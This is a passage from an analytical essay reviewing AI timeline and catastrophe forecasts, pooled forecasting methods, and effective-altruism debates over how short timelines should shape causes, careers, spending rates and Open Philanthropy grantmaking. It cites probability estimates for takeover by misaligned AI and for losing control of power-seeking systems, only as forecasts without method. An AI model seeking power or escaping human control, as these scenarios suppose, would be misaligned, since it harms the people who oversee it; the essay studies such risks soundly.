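| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% |

Differences in timelines explain little of this spread. Kokotajlo and the philosopher Thorstad gave almost the same answer on timelines, yet their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than three million. Kokotajlo thought alignment would probably be difficult and doubted that society would respond adequately. Thorstad wanted a positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and was sceptical that people could lose control permanently.

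The timeline estimates of 10% and 25% look much too low in late 2026, when AI agents already plan and carry out long tasks. The estimates of catastrophe are still almost impossible to score.

### Samotsvety's pooled forecasts

One could also ask people with good forecasting records instead of building a model. Samotsvety was started mainly by Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland as a team on the forecasting platform INFER. They later invited others with strong records, mostly from the site Good Judgment Open. Lifland said the three founders held three of the top four places on INFER's leaderboard. The group's record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months.

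Samotsvety published its first AI forecasts in September 2022. Eleven members took part, and Lifland also pooled the forecasts of the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining.

| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| TAI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
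| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems exist | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

"AGI" here meant AI that changes the world as profoundly as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would, which makes it closer to TAI. The five gave lower estimates of the danger, but slightly higher chances that AGI and TAI would arrive by 2100. If membership of the movement biased the group, it probably affected their view of the risk more than the timing, though five people are a small sample.

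Lifland pooled the answers by dropping the lowest and highest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. If five forecasters gave 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%, the pooled forecast would be about 32%.

1. Dropping the extremes leaves 20%, 30% and 50%.
2. Dividing each probability by its complement gives odds of 0.25, 0.43 and 1.
3. The product of the odds is 0.107, and its cube root is 0.475.
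4. Converting back, 0.475 / 1.475 is about 32%.

A simple average of all five would be 38%. The rule stops one very confident person from dominating the result, but it hides how much the forecasters disagree. The answers behind the 25% figure for takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

In the comments, Lifland said he would trust Samotsvety's figures over those of superforecasters in general, and gave two cases in which he thought it was clear beforehand that superforecasters were wrong. A commenter replied that such cases are easy to find for any group and that a fair comparison would use questions chosen in advance, and Lifland agreed.

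Samotsvety was also not an independent check on Carlsmith, because most members had at least skimmed his report and the group had discussed it section by section over several weeks. Some also gave weight to Davidson's base rates and to Laplace's rule. Where these estimates agree, the agreement partly reflects shared sources.

### The January 2023 update

Four months later, eight members forecast again at Epoch AI's request. Samotsvety now gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The members' medians ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. This time the headline figures were simple averages, but pooling the odds gives nearly the same results.

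The group wrote that its earlier forecasts had been "a bit lower". The change looks larger than that, since its forecast rose from 32% by late 2042 to 50% by 2041. Members said they had thought more about the subject, spent time with the latest systems and come to rely more on picturing progress year by year. But they had also changed the definition of what they were forecasting, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from members changing their minds.

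AGI now meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the AI and human contestants try hard to prove they are human. The human contestants had to be in the top 5% for general knowledge and able to consult experts. To pass, the AI had to seem more human to at least half of the judges than at least a third of the human contestants did.

A commenter on the forum objected that judges might still unmask an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and that an AI might pass the test but change little because of regulation or cost. The commenter preferred forecasts of economic growth or world energy use. Samotsvety had noticed the first problem and told members to follow the spirit of the definition, which avoids silly edge cases but makes the forecast harder to score. The group also acknowledged that members who think AI is important may have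 been more likely to take part. The 2030 forecast has four years left.

### Outside checks

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasoning. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The five AI experts who answered gave 9%.

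Samotsvety's 31% is thirty times the superforecasters' figure, but the two figures are for different events. The tournament's question about "advanced AI" is closer to Samotsvety's, because it included a two-hour adversarial Turing test alongside tests of knowledge, programming and game-playing. The median forecast on that question was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The tournament also stopped taking forecasts a month before ChatGPT was released.

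The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on the wording. They gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100, but in a survey after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when it was defined by its effect on labour and the economy. In the same survey, they gave a 3.8% chance of TAI by 2070, defined as a year of more than 15% economic growth, and a 3% chance of such a year by 2100. These two answers are inconsistent, because the probability by 2100 must be at least as high as the probability by 2070. Hadshar also noted that there is little evidence on whether superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. Forecasts like these are therefore good evidence of what informed people believed and how much they disagreed, but much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive.

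*AGI and the EMH*, posted on the EA Forum by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023), uses financial markets rather than surveys as a check on AI timelines. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in 20 years have less reason to save now. Either belief, if widespread, should raise long-term interest rates after inflation. Those rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither outcome soon.

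The argument is strong against anyone who thinks explosive growth is both near and obvious. Carlsmith gave the evidence from markets as one reason he had become somewhat more sceptical of his own view. But this evidence shows only what investors believed, and most of them had probably never considered the question. An investor who disagrees can bet on rising rates, but the bet pays off only if others change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. The argument also concerns growth or extinction, so it has little bearing on an AGI that passes tests and changes the economy slowly.

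## What short timelines were said to change: causes and careers

The value of preparing for a scenario is the probability that it happens multiplied by the difference the preparation would make if it did. The research group Forethought, in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, calls the second quantity "leverage", and most of the forum's arguments about how to act on a timeline are about leverage. Someone who gives short timelines a 20% chance should prepare for them only if that work would achieve more than four times as much under short timelines as the alternative would under long ones, because long timelines are four times as likely.

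The fourfold requirement assumes that work is wasted if AI arrives on the other schedule. Suppose instead that work aimed at short timelines keeps half its value if timelines are long, while work aimed at long timelines is worthless if AI arrives early. With a 20% chance of short timelines, the short-timelines work keeps 0.6 of its full value on average (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), and the long-timelines work keeps 0.8. To match that, the short-timelines work has to achieve only a third more, rather than four times as much.

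### Which scenario is easier to influence?

In November 2020, Kokotajlo asked readers *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* His timelines were getting shorter, and he and many of his colleagues were rethinking their priorities. He suggested that AI safety may be more neglected if AI comes soon, because the people who already worry about it would then make up a large share of everyone who ever works on the problem. If AI comes later, governments and other researchers will have had time to join in.

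Later writers added that work on an early scenario can't be put off until later. For example, 500 people might think AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. To give both scenarios the same number of working hours, they should all spend the first decade on the early one, because if AI doesn't arrive by then, they will have the second decade for the late one. But equal hours are an odd goal, and some work for the late scenario can't wait ten years. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) had already listed kinds of work that gain from an early start, such as growing the field and tasks whose steps must be done in sequence.

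The answers on LessWrong included other reasons to prioritise short-timeline scenarios. People can guess which companies would build transformative AI if it came soon, and some people who care about safety already work there. If it came later, a national government or a less sympathetic company might build it instead. Other disasters could also strike first, which discounts the value of distant scenarios much as an interest rate would.

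The main argument for planning around longer timelines was that much of the field was young. A student can't become a senior official in three years, and few people without such a position could do much if a company were about to build transformative AI. Longer timelines leave time to build career capital (skills, credentials and contacts that make a person more useful later) and to finish slow projects such as international agreements. One respondent therefore ignored anything sooner than four years away and focused on the range from 4 to 25 years. Another doubted that safety work would be neglected only if timelines were short, because after a very long wait people might have lost interest in AI and dismissed safety researchers as doomsayers.

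*What timelines to act on*, Delaney's newer summary of these arguments, shows how their implications depend on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely should expect much of the remaining danger to lie in unusually short timelines, when nobody has had time to prepare. But someone who thinks it is almost certain should look for the few futures in which humanity survives, and those probably have long timelines. So two people with the same median timeline can reasonably make opposite plans if they disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

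Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* also estimated that the future is worth 30–50% more under medium timelines than under short ones, and 55–90% more than under long ones. The main worries were that a few people could seize extreme power under short timelines and that authoritarian governments would grow more influential under long ones. Preventing an AI takeover does more good when the future it saves is better, but these differences are all smaller than a factor of two and very speculative. How much work carries over from one scenario to another probably matters more, and it is easier to judge.

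### Should everyone work on AI?

The boldest conclusion about causes was that longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, should work on AI unless they have personal reasons to do something else. Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace argued for this in *Longtermists Should Work on AI* in August 2022. They reasoned that longtermists should want humanity to survive and the things they value to grow as fast as possible, and that superintelligent AI would have an enormous effect on both, so no realistic future is neutral with respect to AI. They thought that even most longtermists with a background in biology should switch. Their definition of AI work included fundraising, coaching and writing fiction.

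They said the crux was biological risk. Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that AI was about three times as likely as engineered or natural pandemics to destroy humanity's future. Campos thought this greatly overstated the danger from pandemics. He believed that about 1,000 survivors could be enough for the species to recover, and that routine genetic sequencing would catch a virus that spread without symptoms.

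Tom Shlomi answered that humanity has to survive until AGI to benefit from it, and that somebody very well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce total risk more by doing that. Another commenter, Arepo, pointed out that a collapse could leave survivors who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. If the chance of never rebuilding were 10%, a collapse would be a tenth as bad as extinction, which is not a large reduction given the other uncertainties. Campos replied that pandemics would need more than a 5% chance of causing such a collapse this century to overturn his recommendation that about 95% of longtermists should work on AI.

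He also challenged critics to describe, with probabilities, how a pandemic could kill everyone. Ben Stewart replied that a detailed answer would probably be dangerous to publish. This is a fair reply, so the lack of public scenarios is weak evidence that none exist.

The argument gives longtermists good reason to take AI seriously, but the 95% claim is much too strong. On Ord's figures, if both risks are equally easy to reduce per unit of effort, anyone more than three times as effective in biosecurity as in AI should stay in biosecurity. To avoid this conclusion, Campos needed his own much lower estimate of biological risk, which was the claim his critics disputed.

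Short timelines weaken the case for slow projects in other causes. One forum commenter noted that a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important if the median estimate for AGI is 20 years away. A project that takes three years to have its effect loses little importance.

### Would better dates change any decision?

When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, she wrote that the change should in theory shift money towards AI and away from causes such as biosecurity. In practice it made no difference, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI but lacked people to find and evaluate grants. She expected the biggest change in her own behaviour to be expressing more urgency when recruiting.

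A month earlier, Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, had argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* that most useful actions were the same across any reasonable range of dates. He agreed that one year and a hundred years call for different plans, but argued that either way companies needed better risk assessment and governments needed competent staff and the beginnings of serious regulation. He and his colleagues had been confident that language and image models would improve a lot between 2020 and 2022, but he wrote that this "didn't help us prepare *that* much", because people still had to study each system's risks when it arrived and coordinate with other organisations.

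The best objection in the comments was that timelines matter for very expensive projects. Keeping a preferred AI company at the frontier could absorb all the money in effective altruism. If the result is useful only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of AGI by then justifies paying twice as much. Brundage replied that he would mention this as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post. He still thought such spending was less sensitive to timelines than it looked, since it could also shape norms and policies if AGI came later.

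Spending rates are where a date has the most direct effect. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. The model works as follows:

1. Each year the funder spends some money on safety research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.
2. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is.
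3. The chance that AGI goes well depends on preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.
4. The model weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, and searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

With a median AGI date of 2030, the recommended spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 25–35% of the funder's capital each year, depending on how hard it is to make AGI safe. With a median of 2050, it was about 5–15%. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3%. If AGI is near, a harder safety problem calls for faster spending. If AGI is far off, a harder problem instead favors saving until the funder can afford to reach the level where additional spending makes the most difference.

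An earlier model gave much lower rates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommended spending about 3% a year within a few decades of the median date. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reported that even an aggressive timeline never pushed the rate above 5%, with the caveat "If this model is correct. Which it's not." In both models, shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the amount differs by up to a factor of seven and so depends mostly on the modeller's other assumptions. A commenter on the forum copy of Cook and Corlouer's post found it very counterintuitive that the heaviest spending came after the most likely year for AGI, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model.

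Some of those assumptions failed almost at once. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI risk, growing at 20% a year at first, and named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders. FTX collapsed the following month. Spending 30% of $4 billion would also have meant placing $1.2 billion a year, when Open Philanthropy was struggling to place far smaller sums. Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger said in *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* that the longtermist team was "significantly underspending its budget" because it didn't know where to put the money.

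### Do short timelines make other causes useless?

By 2025, some people working on causes other than AI had begun to doubt their projects. In *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2025) reported often hearing such doubts at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, and similar ones from potential funders. It examined three arguments for giving up on everything except AI.

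Rethink Priorities replied to the argument that aligned AI will solve the other problems anyway by saying that a lack of intelligence is often not what keeps a problem unsolved. Cheap cultured meat, for example, would still need factories, buyers and legal approval, and meat companies will have AI too. An AI that does what most people want might make factory farming more efficient instead of ending it. Even if AI does solve a problem in five years, reducing the harm until then is still worthwhile.

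The argument that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters, is decisive only for someone nearly certain of disaster. A person who gives disaster a 10% chance should expect work on poverty or animal welfare to keep most of its value in the other 90% of cases.

One argument was that AI will change the world so much that current plans are pointless. Rethink Priorities answered that the same reasoning would undermine much current work on AI, and that pausing other causes would scatter the people who know how to work on them.

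These replies are mostly convincing, but several commenters thought they missed the main question. Work on AI can be a better use of the next dollar even if a malaria charity remains as effective as ever. Rethink Priorities had asked only whether AI makes work on other causes less valuable, and had deliberately set aside whether AI is a more important cause. Another commenter suggested that AI might remove 50–90% of the value of other work, enough to move a lot of money. Rethink Priorities answered that no single discount could apply to all other work, because AI could make some projects more valuable. For example, restricting the ingredients for biological weapons matters more if AI supplies the knowledge people lack to make the weapons.

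The length of a project is a good first test of whether short timelines should affect it. A commenter noted that insecticide-treated bed nets, one of the movement's most heavily funded programmes, last only about three years. AI is a reason to stop buying them only if it will transform malaria control within about that time. A 30-year project to change a country's institutions needs a much stronger justification if timelines are short.

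Others wanted to change what counts as work on AI. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (January 2025) argued that every cause should account for transformative AI in its plans. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, proposed that the movement take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including the welfare of AI systems and their ability to persuade people. Broadening AI work in these ways makes the choice between AI and other causes less stark, but someone still has to decide how to divide resources among its parts.

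### Should anyone skip a PhD?

Some people thought the world had only about as much time left as a PhD takes. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (March 2023), Alex Lawsen, an adviser at the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gave his personal view that a person's fit with a particular PhD mattered far more than the median date for AGI. He used a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus to explain why.

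The median on that forecast was July 2027. It gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years from the time of writing. If work done after AGI is worthless, delaying a career by six years keeps 41/91 of its value, or 45%, so the delay is worth it if it makes the person a bit more than twice as effective. Lawsen added that forecasts like this are unreliable, and that allowing for this should spread the probability over a wider range of years.

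The calculation is rough, and it gives no value to work done during the six years of training. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objected to people who told her that a PhD was obviously out of the question. A doctoral student can do useful work from the start, and has some authority and a flexible schedule. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore also described people who treated the median forecast as a deadline. They dropped promising projects because the results might not peak until 2029, then spent months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse.

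Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that timelines had shortened significantly between 2022 and 2024 and that many people should reassess their plans. General movement building, for example, looked less attractive compared with direct work on AI. But he opposed changing plans from month to month. He thought many people should still build career capital into the 2030s, because it could make them about ten times more effective. By Lawsen's method, a tenfold gain would justify the delay even if there were only slightly more than a 10% chance that AGI would not arrive before the delay ended. But Todd gave no data for this figure, and few people can expect a tenfold gain.

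Delaney advised dividing the work, with people already inside AI companies or key government offices concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* makes a similar point about a master's degree, which is little help if AI arrives before the student graduates but is otherwise a flexible investment. Research designed for a distant future is less flexible, because researchers have to guess what AI will look like by then.

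A first-year university student described the dilemma well in early 2025. The student's median for AI that could do AI research was 2060, with a 25% chance by 2040. Rushing through a degree to join an AI company might be right if such AI came within five years, but would otherwise leave the student with shallow skills and little experience. The student decided to keep to the existing plan and switch if cautious forecasters moved their dates to before 2040. That seems sensible, provided the forecasts change early enough for the student to act on them.

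Social pressure made it harder to think clearly about these questions. Cotra observed in 2022 that most of her friends intuitively believed in short timelines, which probably helped many of them feel justified in betting their careers on AI. Her own career choices also looked better under her new timelines than under her old ones. By 2025 another forum writer worried that questioning short timelines had become low-status and could cost people funding. These are impressions, and nobody has measured the effect. But people who have already changed careers because of short timelines have a motive to believe in them.

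### Did the forecasts control the money?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky alleged that the pressure at Open Philanthropy had instead favored longer timelines and lower risk estimates. He believed that Cotra's 2050 median and Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate had controlled the funder's grants at the expense of views he considered better. He recalled staff telling him that his own institute would have to satisfy the thinking in these reports to get money. He asked insiders to contradict him but set a demanding test. They would have to show that before ChatGPT, people who expected AI sooner or thought disaster more likely had real power over large sums, or that the funder had put its reputation behind their views.

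Some replies were about what people had believed. Ord cited his 2017 exercise, which had a middle estimate of 2034. This is good evidence against the charge that Oxford as a whole expected AGI late, but it doesn't show what Open Philanthropy did with its money. MacAskill admitted that he had been wrong about timelines at the time, but said people shouldn't treat him as representative of Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt had seen the reports as sincere attempts to reason in public. Yudkowsky agreed that they were sincere, but said that sincere people can still end up with self-serving beliefs.

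The replies about grants were on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post. A researcher who had worked at an academic centre funded by Open Philanthropy accepted Yudkowsky's description of the organisation's beliefs in about 2020, but thought those beliefs had made little difference to technical grants, because nearly everyone prefers to act on scenarios with early AI and high risk, which are easier to influence. Another commenter believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios, and cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the chance of AI by 2036 was important to how highly he ranked the cause.

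This is the probability-times-leverage argument, and it is the best answer to Yudkowsky. A funder with a median forecast of 2050 can still spend most of its money preparing for 2035. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, because he thought that when funders say AI is probably far off and probably safe but pay for papers just in case, the papers do more harm than good, since researchers know what their funder believes. The former grantee remembered Open Philanthropy staff refusing to share their views for this reason.

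In a later reply to Yudkowsky, someone who had worked on Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, said that its basic argument was in place by December 2021. So Open Philanthropy was paying for research that pointed to shorter timelines well before ChatGPT, though this doesn't show that it based any grants on that research. Yudkowsky said that when the funder ran a contest for essays that might change its views, all the prize money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. If so, that supports his view of what the funder publicly rewarded, but it doesn't show how the funder chose its grants.

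The public grant records give only a partial picture. 22tom (*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 2024) counted $28 million in technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy by late October 2024, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. Total funding had fallen since 2022, and funding for work other than evaluations had fallen by about 80%. Forecast dates had moved earlier over the same period, so they clearly weren't the only influence on the total. Open Philanthropy's available assets had also halved before partly recovering. Peter Favaloro, who makes these grants at Open Philanthropy, blamed a shortage of grantmakers and said the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. That matches what Cotra had said in 2022.

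Totals like these can't settle the dispute because they don't show which timelines a grant was meant for. Evaluations can help if AI arrives in three years, but they may also build expertise that lasts for decades. The internal reasoning behind grants made before November 2022 and the applications that Open Philanthropy turned down would be better evidence. Without them, both sides rely mostly on what people remember.
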